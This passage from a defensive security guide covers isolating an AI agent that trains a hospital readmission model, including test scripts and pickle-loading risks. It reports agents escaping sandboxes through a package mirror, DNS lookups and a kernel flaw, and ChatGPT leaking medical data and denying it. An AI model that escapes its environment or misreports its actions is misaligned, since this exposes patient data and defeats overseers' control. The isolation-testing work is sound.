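The extra kernel slows some operations. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and slows sequential file reads by about 20% to 40%. Those agents spent most of their time waiting for a remote model, so slow file access hardly mattered. It would matter more for training on thousands of scans, but a 0.6-megabyte table loads almost instantly with or without gVisor.

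A microVM has its own complete kernel, and the hardware separates it from the host. According to *SideKernel* (2026), an attacker would have to escape the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Amazon's cloud runs customers' code in microVMs.

Some researchers consider even an ordinary virtual machine too weak to contain a determined agent. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one hardware-protected virtual machine and the program that enforces the agent's rules in another. All network and file requests from the first machine must pass through the second. An agent that takes over its own kernel therefore still cannot change the rules or the log. In a prototype on a small development board, network throughput fell by 51% to 70%. Data can still leak, for example through the timing of operations, and the design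 cannot detect whether a permitted action has a bad purpose.

For the readmission model, a plain container with the restrictions above is probably enough if the host can stay offline during the run, because code that escapes still has no internet connection. If the host must stay online, a microVM is worth the extra effort. The hospital's job suits a microVM well, since training on 5,000 rows rarely needs a graphics processor.

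### Why a disabled network is not an air gap

When a container's network is off but its host is online, only software stops the container from using the host's connection. If malicious code escaped the container, it could send out the whole table in a second. On a strictly air-gapped computer, the same code would have no network connection to send it over.

Many systems described as "air-gapped" are only partly isolated. A host may have no route to the internet but still reach the hospital's internal network, where other computers are online. GitLab, a software development platform, publishes instructions for running its coding agents offline, which list three ways to bring files in: physical media, a cross-domain solution (a controlled device that passes approved files between two networks) and a bastion host (a guarded computer through which staff reach the inner network). An offline network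 with a bastion host is not air-gapped, because it is still connected to another network.

People using a truly air-gapped system still have to carry software in and the finished model out. The drive they use can also bring in malicious code or take out patient data.

### Staging the files

The hospital needs a connected machine for downloads, which never holds patient data, and the machine that will run the agent. The build then goes in this order:

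1. Staff download the container images, packages, language model, any pre-trained biomedical models, and documentation for the main libraries. They choose an exact version of each.
2. They check the publishers' signatures where these exist and record a hash of every file.
3. They carry the files to the offline machine and compare the hashes again.
4. They run the whole system there on an invented table, with the network already off.
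5. Only then do they copy in the real table and start the job.

The files fit on one external drive. In GitLab's example, the program that serves the language model takes up 9 gigabytes before unpacking, the agent's image half a gigabyte, and the model weights about 48 gigabytes.

Staff have to check image signatures on the connected machine, because neither of the tools GitLab suggests for saving images copies the signatures. An image's own hash can change when a tool repacks it, so it is safest to compare the archive file's hash before and after transport, and then record the hash that the offline machine assigns to the image.

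The rehearsal on invented data catches programs that try to use the network. Older versions of GitLab's agent image download a command-line tool each time a job starts. Another component delays every request by 20 seconds while it tries to contact GitLab's customer portal, unless staff change two settings. These problems are easy to fix before patient data is on the machine. If they first appear afterwards, someone may be tempted to turn the network back on briefly.

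### When the agent wants another package

The need for packages is probably the most common reason to leave a network open. Agentomics' agent can install software at any time, and an agent that cannot install software may waste hours trying. The hospital can install all the packages in advance, provide an offline mirror (a local copy of a package collection), or use an allowlisting gateway, which forwards requests only to approved sites.

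| Arrangement | Packages the agent can use | What can leave | Work for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preinstalled environment | Those in the image | Nothing | Choosing the packages, and rebuilding the image if one is missing |
| Offline mirror | Those in the copied collection | Nothing | Copying packages with everything they depend on, and updating them |
| Allowlisting gateway | Any on the approved sites | Whatever a request to an approved site can carry | Maintaining the list, judging requests and reading logs |

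A preinstalled environment is the simplest to secure. *Context Has a Price* (2026), a study of coding agents, used one with an unprivileged account, no network, a time limit on every command and a read-only set of Python packages for each task. The known correct solution passed its tests in 293 of 304 tasks, so even a perfect agent would have failed the other 11. The hospital can check its environment in the same way by running a simple training script that its staff wrote.

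*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using a shared image of about 1.1 gigabytes with Python and a few scientific libraries, and the model downloads anything else it needs. Separate images for thousands of tasks can take up to 6 terabytes, so sharing one saves a lot of space. A hospital with a single job would save little space and would have to give the container network access.

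A mirror lets the agent install packages while the container stays offline. For Python, the mirror can be a folder of package files. Two settings make pip, Python's package installer, look in that folder instead of online. The agent's usual install commands then work as long as the folder contains the packages it requests.

Staff can find out which packages to copy by letting the agent work on a table of made-up data on the connected machine and noting what it installs. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a similar split as a defence against prompt injection, where untrusted content is read in a stage without network access and kept out of the stage that has it. Here the patients' data takes the place of the untrusted content.

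The mirror should hold fixed package versions. Vyskočil and colleagues warn that trustworthy packages can turn malicious in a minor update, and point to attacks on two well-known packages in March and May 2026. A fixed mirror does not pick up such updates automatically. It also misses security fixes until staff refresh it, but this matters less while the container has no network.

Whichever arrangement the hospital chooses, the agent's instructions should list the available packages and state that there is no internet. Otherwise, the agent may keep retrying an installation that cannot succeed. In *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), a language model reviewed agents' attempts at long biology analyses and found repetitive retries about 2.2 times as often in the lowest-scoring group as across all attempts.

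#### BixBench3's gateway

BixBench3 is also an example of an allowlisting gateway. It gives agents the raw data from 20 published studies and asks them to redo the analyses. Each agent works in a container with Python, R and several package managers, reads the data from a read-only folder and has 24 hours. All its web traffic passes through a separate gateway, which lets it reach package registries and similar sites without asking. For anything else, the agent submits a web address and a reason, and a language model decides whether to allow access. If the model approves, the system either opens the site to the agent or downloads the file for it.

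Koch and colleagues built this gateway to stop agents from copying answers. The judging model blocks access to the original papers and their processed results. The raw data was already public, so the gateway did not have to prevent it from leaking.

The hospital has the opposite problem, and a gateway is much weaker against it. A request to an approved site can carry data, which the site may pass on. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a paper about a microVM sandbox, warns that a permitted host can relay data if it fetches files on a caller's behalf. Its example, the Go programming language's package proxy, is one of BixBench3's pre-approved sites. The agent's stated reason for a request can also contain patient details, which leave the hospital if the judge is a remote model.

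Downloading a file for the agent is safer than giving it access to a website, and hospital staff can do the downloading by hand. The agent writes the name of a missing package to its output folder. A staff member reads the name, downloads the package on the connected machine and adds it to the mirror for the next run.

### Limiting what the container can touch

The agent needs to read the table but not change it, so the engine should mount it read-only. It is best to mount only the CSV file, because the folder around it may hold older exports or notes. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, left build tools out of their container so that agents could not build and run the programs they were studying. But one of the ten task folders contained a ready-built copy of the program, and agents used it in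 27 of the 36 runs on that task.

The agent also needs one writable folder for its scripts and models. The rest of the file system can be read-only, apart from temporary space that disappears after the run. Staff can then find everything the agent leaves behind in one place.

Passwords, access keys and the user's home folder should stay outside the container. Tracekit Box leaves out common credential files when it copies a project into its microVM. Local inference makes this easier for the hospital, since the agent doesn't need a key for a model provider.

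The container engine's control socket must stay outside the container too. Programs use this file to send commands to Docker's daemon, the background service that starts containers and usually runs as root. How-To Geek calls the daemon Docker's largest attack surface. An agent with access to the socket could have the daemon start another container with full access to the host, bypassing all the other restrictions. Some development tools mount the socket for convenience, so staff should check whether it is mounted.

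Limits on time and disk space mostly protect against accidents. García-Carrasco and colleagues capped their temporary folders at 8 and 2 gigabytes after their smallest model got into a loop and filled the disk. They also raised the benchmark's usual time limit from one hour to two per run, because the shorter limit cut off too many runs by the slowest models. A hospital that switches to a slower local model should expect fewer passes in the same eight hours.

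Their timer ran inside the container. An agent with a shell might be able to stop a timer that runs under the same account, so a timer on the host is safer.

Docker can assign a whole graphics processor to a container, but it has no simple setting to limit how much of the processor's memory the container uses. If the language model and the training job share a card, one can crash the other by using up the card's memory. Running them on separate cards avoids this. If the job can run without a graphics processor, giving the agent none is safer still, because a container that uses one can send requests to the host's graphics driver, another large piece of privileged code.

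### Reaching the model without a network

If the harness runs inside the container, it still has to reach the language model. It can do this without a network through a Unix socket, a special file that two programs on the same machine use to exchange data. The hospital puts the model server's socket in a folder that contains nothing else and mounts that folder into the agent's container. The agent can then send requests to the model but has no other connection.

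A mounted socket works because both containers share the host's kernel. gVisor blocks such sockets by default, so staff have to allow this one. A microVM has its own kernel, so it needs vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. Ghosh's microVMs have no network card and communicate only through three vsock ports. They cannot look up internet addresses, which closes a route that network filters can miss. Ghosh notes that OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent had reached an outside chatbot through such look-ups.

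Docker can also create an internal network, which connects containers to each other but not to the outside. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent on such a network that could reach a model proxy but not the internet. Its shell commands could not reach the internet even if someone turned its web tools back on. But the proxy gave access to models from several providers, so this set-up alone would not stop patient rows from leaving in prompts. García-Carrasco and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware and let the agent's container reach only the model server and the server that tested the agent's answers.

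An internal network is easier to set up because most harnesses expect a web address, but it exposes more. The agent can try every port on the connected containers and, in Docker's standard configuration, services on the host that listen on the network's gateway address. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that an attacker who can reach an exploitable service on the host doesn't need to gain more privileges inside the container.

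The harness can also run outside the container and pass in only the commands, so the container needs no connection to the model. But the harness then needs permission to run commands in containers, which amounts to root access on the host in a standard Docker installation. Keeping the harness inside is the better choice because Zhang and colleagues found so many flaws in one harness.

The model server must have no outbound network access either, even if nobody has tampered with it, because many serving programs do more than answer prompts. Ollama, for example, can download and upload models on request. If the server were online, the agent could reach the internet through it without breaking any isolation. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking outbound connections by default where an agent's requests come from inside a trusted network, because this can stop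 an attack even after the model is compromised.

### A configuration for the hospital

The following commands start the readmission job with Docker on Linux. Each image variable holds an exact image hash.

```bash
# The model server has no network and cannot change its weights.
docker run --detach --name model --network none --gpus device=0 \
  --env OLLAMA_MODELS=/models --volume /srv/models:/models:ro \
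  "$OLLAMA_IMAGE"
```

# A relay makes the server available as a socket file in /srv/llm.
docker run --detach --network container:model --volume /srv/llm:/llm \
  "$SOCAT_IMAGE" UNIX-LISTEN:/llm/model.sock,fork,mode=666 \
  TCP:127.0.0.1:11434

agent=(
  --network none                          # loopback only
  --read-only                             # system files cannot change
  --user 1500:1500                        # an ordinary account, not root
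  --cap-drop ALL                          # none of root's powers
  --security-opt no-new-privileges        # and no way to regain them
  --memory 32g --cpus 8 --pids-limit 512  # memory, processors, processes
  --log-opt max-size=100m                 # output cannot fill the disk
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=8g                    # temporary space
  --volume /srv/job/patients.csv:/data/patients.csv:ro
  --volume /srv/packages:/packages:ro     # offline mirror
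  --env PIP_NO_INDEX=1 --env PIP_FIND_LINKS=/packages
  --volume /srv/job/out:/out              # the one lasting writable folder
  --env HOME=/out                         # extra packages go here
  --volume /srv/llm:/llm:ro               # the model's socket
)
docker run --detach --name readmission "${agent[@]}" "$AGENT_IMAGE"

# The host stops the job after eight hours.
timeout 8h docker wait readmission || docker kill readmission
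```

The relay is socat, a small program that copies data between two connections. It shares the model server's network namespace, so it has no outside connection either. The agent's image needs a second relay that makes the socket available at a local web address, because Agentomics connects to Ollama that way.

Docker cannot easily limit the size of a mounted folder, so `/srv/job/out` should be on its own small disk partition, and account 1500 must be able to write to it. Docker applies its default system-call filter automatically. The agent has no graphics processor here, but staff can add `--gpus device=1` if the job needs one.

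Mounting the model's socket read-only stops the agent from deleting or replacing it, but the agent can still send requests through it. For the same reason, mounting Docker's control socket read-only would not make it safe.

### Terok

Terok, an open-source environment by Vyskočil and colleagues at the Helmholtz research centre in Dresden, combines many of these measures in one program. The researchers treat the language model, any instructions hidden in the data and all code the agent writes as untrusted. The agent can take any action inside its container without asking for approval. The researchers first assumed that the container alone would be enough, but soon found that it left other risks and added three more safeguards.

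The first is a firewall that blocks outbound connections unless the user has allowed them. Terok can start with a ready-made list of permitted sites, shows a notification when the agent tries to reach another one, and keeps a log. A credential vault keeps passwords and keys outside the container and inserts them into outgoing requests, so the agent can use a key without seeing it. The last safeguard is that the agent works on a separate copy of the project's code repository, and a person decides which changes go into the original.

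Terok runs containers with Podman, an engine that needs neither root access nor a permanent daemon. This removes the problem of a control socket with root's powers. Users can also choose a microVM, though this option is still experimental.

The hospital would have to change some of Terok's defaults, because Terok is meant for software developers, who need the internet for packages and code. For patient data, the list of permitted sites should contain only the local model server, and users should not be able to extend it from a notification. Vyskočil and colleagues expect most developers to give in and choose "allow all" when an agent asks for approval of every command, and frequent firewall notifications could well have the same effect. The hospital can treat its output folder like the separate repository, so that nothing leaves until a person has reviewed it.

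Terok leaves several risks open. Vyskočil and colleagues trust the host, its kernel and Podman's isolation, so they don't cover escapes from the container or microVM, or a host that an attacker already controls. They know of no check that would protect against a dishonest model provider, and recommend having another provider, a self-hosted model or at least the ability to host one as a fallback. Human review can also miss malicious code, particularly if the agent hides it. The paper reports no tests of the safeguards, so a hospital that uses Terok has to test them on its own installation.

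## Testing whether the isolation holds

The commands in the previous section should leave the agent's container with no connection to the outside. The hospital still has to test this on its own machine, because a configuration can look right and leave a path open. In four cases that became public in 2026, OpenAI or Amazon believed an environment was closed when it wasn't.

### Four environments with a way out

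ChatGPT runs Python code for data analysis in a container that OpenAI described as unable to make direct outbound requests. Ordinary web connections from the container did fail, but programs inside it could still use the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that DNS access was enough to leak medical data. The researchers built a customised ChatGPT to act as a personal doctor, then gave it a PDF of laboratory results that included a patient's name. Their server received the name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. When they asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere, it replied that it had not.

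OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. AWS originally said that the sandbox mode of its code interpreter provided "complete isolation with no external access". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that programs in this mode could still look up public domain names, and confirmed that data could leave through these lookups. BeyondTrust, another security company, found the same gap separately.

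Unit 42 reported the problem in November 2025. AWS then changed its developer guide to say that sandbox mode can look up domain names and reach S3, Amazon's file storage. For complete isolation, AWS recommends a different mode that uses a virtual private cloud (VPC), a network that the customer configures and can protect with a DNS firewall. The firewall is essential, because haitmg.pl's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, a practitioner's retest from April 2026, found that VPC mode without one still let DNS lookups out.

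OpenAI's July incident, in which agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills, began with a package mirror. The agents' containers had no direct internet access and got their software packages from the mirror, a server inside OpenAI's network that could fetch files from the internet. The agents exploited flaws in this server to make requests of their own, first succeeding on 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access around then, but OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not yet understood what this implied. In late June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

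The mirror broke down under the agents' activity on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter rules. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new mirror failed. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through it using a different, previously unknown flaw. After discovering the break-in, OpenAI removed the mirror and at first cut off all outbound access from these containers. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls.

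Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on an agent that reached the internet during training on 20 September. The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When it could not find the answer to its task, it discovered that the environment's DNS server could reach the public internet and used the server to send questions to an outside chatbot. In its safety case (its argument that the training was safe), OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A reviewer acknowledged an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

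OpenAI added blocking at two independent layers and restricted DNS queries, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026). It also paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. These agents found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, some of which let them reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

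Outside confirmation of OpenAI's repairs is limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, found several other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

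In all four cases, data could leave through a service that the operators had left available so that programs would work normally. Three of the services looked up names and one supplied packages. A test of the hospital's container therefore has to cover every service the agent can reach, as well as ordinary web connections.

### Why name lookup can carry data

A program that needs the numeric address for a domain name sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up the address. If the resolver does not have the address stored, it queries the name server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner controls this name server and can record every query it receives.

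The program chooses which name to look up, so it can put data in the name. The DNS resolver then passes that data to the domain's owner, even though the program has contacted only the resolver. A firewall that blocks web connections from the container does not stop this. The domain's owner can also send instructions back in the answer.

A name can have at most 253 characters, but a single lookup could still carry one patient's age, postcode and diagnosis. If each lookup carried 100 characters of data, 6,000 lookups would carry all 600,000 characters of the hospital's table. At one lookup per second, this would take 100 minutes, less time than OpenAI needed to stop the September run after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

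An operator can either filter DNS lookups or remove the resolver. A filter has to classify every name correctly, and even a permitted domain is a risk if a service there forwards queries. The September agent got out through a gap in such a filter. With the resolver removed, the container cannot reach any DNS server, so the operator needs no rule to separate harmless queries from harmful ones.

The option `--network none` removes access to the resolver along with the rest of the network. Deleting the resolver's address from the container's settings is much weaker, because a program can contact a DNS server directly if the container still has a connection. The hospital's agent does not need DNS lookups, because it reaches the language model through a socket file and installs packages from a local folder.

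A hospital that uses Docker's internal network instead has to be more careful, because Docker runs a resolver that lets containers on the network find each other by name, and older versions could forward other queries to outside servers. Filtering is still useful in cloud services where the customer cannot remove the resolver, and the filter should block every name except those on a short list.

### Hostile instructions and unfinished tasks

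Check Point and Unit 42 studied attacks in which someone writes a malicious prompt or program and sets up a server to receive the data. In OpenAI's two incidents, nobody told the agents to leave their environment. They found another way to complete a task when their normal tools weren't enough.

Agents were much more likely to discuss difficult tasks on the message board they had improvised on the package mirror. The July test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them in OpenAI's internal evaluations. These 198 tasks are 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents' participation in the board's discussions also rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed them.

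Removing free text from the hospital's table reduces the risk of hostile instructions but doesn't help when an agent is stuck. The hospital should also make the task possible to finish, by providing the right packages and enough memory, and tell the agent in its instructions that it can stop and report a problem. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that using the instructions and harness from its commercial products could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI measured this on its own models, so a hospital cannot assume the same reduction for a local one.

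An agent without hostile intent can still leak data. After confirming the connection, the September agent sent 18 questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task. At the hospital, an agent that asked an outside chatbot how to interpret an unusual laboratory value might include the patient's age and diagnosis.

The agent's own account is poor evidence in either case. According to Check Point, ChatGPT did not identify the leak as an external transfer because it assumed its environment could not send data out. People make the same assumption, and Unit 42 warns that customers who trust a sandbox often give the code inside it access rights they would never give to code with an open connection.

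### Testing the hospital's container

Staff should run the test during the rehearsal with invented data. A disconnected host would pass a network test even if the container were badly configured, so staff can connect a laptop to the host by cable to stand in for the internet, while keeping the host off the real one. The laptop runs a web server and a DNS server, which the host uses as its resolver, and records all incoming traffic.

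The script below lists the container's network interfaces and routes, then tries to reach the laptop. It exits with an error if it finds an unexpected interface or reaches the laptop.

```python
# /srv/checks/closure.py
import http.client, socket, sys

test = sys.argv[1]                     # a new number for every test
name = f"test-{test}.probe.example"    # the laptop answers for this name
address = "192.0.2.10"                 # replace with the laptop's address

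def web(host):
    http.client.HTTPConnection(host, timeout=30).request("GET", f"/{test}")

def udp():                             # one packet, with no reply expected
    with socket.socket(socket.AF_INET, socket.SOCK_DGRAM) as s:
        s.sendto(f"test {test}".encode(), (address, 53))

attempts = {
    "web by name": lambda: web(name),
    "web by address": lambda: web(address),
    "raw TCP": lambda: socket.create_connection((address, 9000), timeout=30),
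    "raw UDP": udp,
    "name lookup": lambda: socket.getaddrinfo(name, 80),
}

interfaces = [label for _, label in socket.if_nameindex()]
print("interfaces:", interfaces)       # expected: only lo, the loopback
print(open("/proc/net/route").read())  # expected: a heading and no routes

failed = interfaces != ["lo"]
for label, attempt in attempts.items():
    try:
        attempt()
        print("OPEN  ", label)
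        failed = True
    except OSError as error:
        print("closed", label, error)
sys.exit(failed)
```

Staff first run the script in an ordinary container with its network on. Every attempt should succeed and appear in the laptop's records. Without this step, a mistyped address would look the same as perfect isolation. They then run it with exactly the options that the agent's container will have, and once more in the model server's network:

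```bash
docker run --rm "${agent[@]}" --env RES_OPTIONS=timeout:30 \
  --volume /srv/checks:/checks:ro --entrypoint python3 \
  "$AGENT_IMAGE" /checks/closure.py 17 || exit 1

docker run --rm --network container:model \
  --volume /srv/checks:/checks:ro --entrypoint python3 \
  "$AGENT_IMAGE" /checks/closure.py 18 || exit 1
```

The model server needs its own check because it could become an exit in the same way as OpenAI's package mirror if it has an outside connection. The hospital's mirror is safer in this respect because it is a folder of files and cannot fetch anything.

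Some machines also list tunnel devices that are switched off among their interfaces. Staff can add these to the expected list after checking that they are inactive. If the host uses IPv6, the newer form of internet address, staff should repeat the attempts with the laptop's IPv6 address.

#### Checking from outside

The script's output shows only what a program inside the container can observe. A program can send a UDP packet without learning whether it arrived, and an answer can come after the program has stopped waiting. The September agent's first test questions timed out, and it received an answer only after it raised its script's timeout from 6 to 19 seconds. A test with a short timeout could have recorded that connection as closed.

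AgentCore shows that a sandbox's own status messages are not reliable evidence of isolation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that the environment continued to describe its network access as disabled while researchers extracted files. Unit 42 confirmed that DNS queries could leave the sandbox by finding its test query in the log of its own DNS server.

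The hospital's container passes only if the laptop has recorded nothing from it. Staff should search the records for the test number and for unexpected traffic. Each test needs a new number because a resolver may answer a repeated query from its cache, without the query reaching the laptop.

#### A marked record

The script tests only the routes its author thought of, but a marked record can reveal others. To make one, staff invent a patient and put a unique code in the note column. During the rehearsal, all the patients are invented, so every row can have its own code. Staff let the agent do its whole job, then search for the codes wherever data might turn up, including the laptop's records, the model server's logs and the hospital's backups.

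For the real run, staff can add one marked patient to the 5,000 real ones, ideally at the top of the table, since agents often print the first few rows. Finding the marked patient's code outside the hospital proves a leak, but this test misses many leaks. If 41 random rows left the hospital, the chance that they included the marked one would be less than 1%. A search for the code also fails if a program has compressed or encrypted the data.

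As well as the marked record, staff can put a fake password in a file that the agent can read. They then set the hospital's login system to raise an alarm if anyone tries the password. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems, along with automatic probes that regularly test its controls.

An alarm should stop the job automatically. In June, OpenAI's staff investigated an alarm and let the test continue, and in September the automatic stop did not work. The hospital should therefore trigger an alarm during the rehearsal and check that the container shuts down.

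#### When to repeat the test

A passed test applies only to the configuration that staff tested. They should repeat it after updating Docker or the kernel, switching to a new image, mounting another folder, adding a graphics processor or making any change to the host's network. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from a combination of seemingly unrelated changes.

The simplest approach is to put the two commands above at the start of the script that launches every job, so that a failed check prevents the launch. These routine checks run without the laptop but will still catch an unexpected network interface. Staff need the laptop again whenever something has changed.

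### SandboxEval

Staff don't have to write every check themselves. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents 51 handwritten Python checks for environments that run untrusted code. The researchers tried the checks on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, which runs such code under gVisor with an ordinary user account and a rule that blocks almost all network traffic.

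| What the checks attempt | Checks | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read details of the system, its folders and its files | 19 | Mostly possible, though the code could not see other users or their processes |
| Read, change, run or reassign files | 17 | Many system files readable, but only `/proc` and `/tmp` writable |
| Contact the outside, including by web, DNS, e-mail and cloud storage | 8 | All blocked |
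| Do damage, such as filling the disk, gaining root access or shutting the system down | 7 | All blocked |

Many of the successful reads were harmless, because a program needs to know some things about its system. But some environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, contained keys and internal addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. When Rabin and colleagues ran the checks directly on a research laptop, every route for outside communication worked, and the code could also shut the machine down.

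Some of the results are inferences. To avoid doing harm, the researchers checked whether the code had permission to change a file without changing it, and they used similar substitutes for several of the network and damage checks. They also judged the results from inside the isolated environment, so a message that got out but received no reply could have counted as blocked.

SandboxEval includes a DNS check, which could have exposed the gaps in ChatGPT's container and AgentCore. But none of its 51 checks tries to fetch something from outside through a permitted internal service. OpenAI's environment could therefore have passed the network checks in July even though its package mirror was open to abuse. A hospital that uses SandboxEval should add a check for each service its agent can reach, and write down the expected results beforehand so that unexpected access is easy to spot.

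### What a passed test proves

If the laptop receives nothing, the test shows only that the attempts made did not get out of that container on that machine. If the container has only a loopback interface, its programs have no network path to the outside, even for kinds of connection that nobody tried, as long as the kernel enforces the restriction.

An unknown flaw in the kernel, the host's graphics driver or a proxy (which forwards requests between networks) can break that restriction, and ordinary connection attempts will not reveal it. SandboxEval does not test for flaws in the kernel or the graphics driver either. On 6 July, OpenAI's rebuilt mirror refused three outside requests, but less than two days later agents found another way through it.

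Installing updates promptly closes flaws for which developers have released a fix. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used a recently published kernel flaw to escape a container and take control of the host machine, which a patched kernel would have prevented. But fixes are not always released promptly. While testing its defences, OpenAI found that a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, could let attackers run their own code. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it affected security, but had not released a new version, so a hospital that had installed every available release would still have had the flaw.

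Capable agents attacking the environment can find flaws that a fixed script misses. The hospital can try this on a small scale during the rehearsal by asking its local agent to find any way of reaching the laptop. Staff can fix any route it finds, but if it finds none, a more capable agent still might. After a much larger campaign, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

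No test can rule out an unknown flaw, so staff should unplug the laptop's cable before copying the table and keep the host disconnected while it holds the patient data. Even then, a program that breaks out of the container could hide data in files that staff later take off the machine.

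## Why loading a saved model can run code

When the agent's job ends, the finished model leaves the closed container as a file. If that file is a pickle, loading it runs instructions that no one at the hospital has read.

### A file of instructions

Pickle saves a Python object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. It can save almost any object, including an entire trained model. To load the file, Python follows the steps in order on a simple stack machine, which keeps its working values in a stack and adds or removes them at the top. The object on top of the stack after the last step is the result.

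The steps for plain data are harmless. For the pair (1, 2), the Python documentation's *pickletools* page shows them as putting 1 on the stack, putting 2 on the stack, joining them into a pair, and stopping, plus a little bookkeeping.

A model takes more work, because it consists of objects whose classes (the definitions of how they behave) belong to some library. Pickle writes the name of each class or function to the file, not its code, and Python looks up that name on the machine that loads the file. Some objects also need a function call to rebuild them. Their class can have a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments to the file, and Python makes the call during loading. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a class for weights whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that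 reads the weights from another file.

Ordinary pickle loading is dangerous because it accepts any function name. The stack machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, according to developers' comments in the Chromium browser project's copy of Python's source code. An attacker doesn't need them if the machine can call a function that runs shell commands. Up to version 2.2, Python refused to call many functions unless a programmer had marked them as safe. The developers removed this check in version 2.3 because no one had done enough analysis to show that loading a stranger's pickle was safe, and they saw no use that would justify the effort.

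### A harmless example

The Python documentation's *pickle* page includes a complete pickle of 35 bytes, which anyone can try:

```python
import pickle
pickle.loads(b"cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.")
```

The `\n` marks are line breaks. The rest is six instructions, each one character long, some with text attached.

| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `c` with `os` and `system` | Imports the module `os` and puts its function `system` on the stack | `os.system` |
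| `(` | Adds a marker | `os.system`, marker |
| `S` with `'echo hello world'` | Adds the text | `os.system`, marker, text |
| `t` | Packs everything above the marker into a list of arguments and removes the marker | `os.system`, arguments |
| `R` | Calls the function with the arguments and puts the result in their place | `0` |
| `.` | Stops and returns the top object | empty |

The function `os.system` runs a shell command, in this case `echo`, which prints "hello world". The 0 means the command finished without an error, and Python returns it as the loaded object. A different command in the third instruction could delete a folder or upload a file.

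Someone who receives a model usually opens and uses it in two lines:

```python
model = joblib.load("readmission.joblib")   # the file's instructions run here
risk = model.predict_proba(new_patients)    # first use of the model
```

Any command in the file runs during the first line, before the variable `model` exists, so checking on the next line whether the object is a model is too late. A malicious file can also load a working model after running its command, so good predictions are not evidence that the file is safe.

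### Where pickle turns up

For a table of 5,000 patients, an agent may well choose scikit-learn, a Python library for models such as random forests and logistic regression. Its users commonly save models with joblib, a package that extends pickle to store large arrays efficiently. Loading a joblib file is as risky as loading any other pickle, even though the word "pickle" doesn't appear in its name.

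PyTorch, a neural network library, also relies on pickle. Its `torch.save` function writes a checkpoint, a saved state of the model. In recent versions, the checkpoint is an archive that stores the numbers in separate entries and uses a pickle to describe how they fit together. Many older checkpoints contain the entire model object instead of just its weights, so their pickles must refer to more classes and functions. Checkpoint files usually end in `.pt`, `.pth` or `.bin`.

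Preprocessors are easy to forget, but programmers often pickle them even when they save the model's weights in a safer format. Before the readmission model can use a new patient's row, its fitted preprocessors have to scale the age, fill in missing laboratory values and turn the diagnosis codes into numbers, exactly as in training. Large language models can also come with extra pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights in a safe format.

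Pickle is still common among popular models. Kellas and colleagues, who identified pickle files by their extensions, found them in about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Repositories that offered only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month. An agent that learned to program from public code will probably save its models in pickle format too, unless instructed not to.

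### Why the closed network does not help

The option `--network none` isolates only the agent's container, but malicious instructions in a model file run later, on the machine of whoever loads it. That machine may even be at the first hospital. If a data scientist there copies the model to a desktop computer to look at its scores, any code in the file can reach the scientist's e-mail and shared folders. An automatic check that opens the model on the host carries the same risk. Staff should do all such work inside a container without a network.

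Loading the file once in the closed container isn't a good test of its safety, either. Code can behave differently on different machines, so a file that does nothing suspicious in the container may still do harm at the second hospital.

### Looking for dangerous calls

The command `python -m pickletools`, followed by the file name, lists a pickle's instructions without running them. Staff should take care not to confuse it with `python -m pickle`, which loads the file and therefore runs the instructions.

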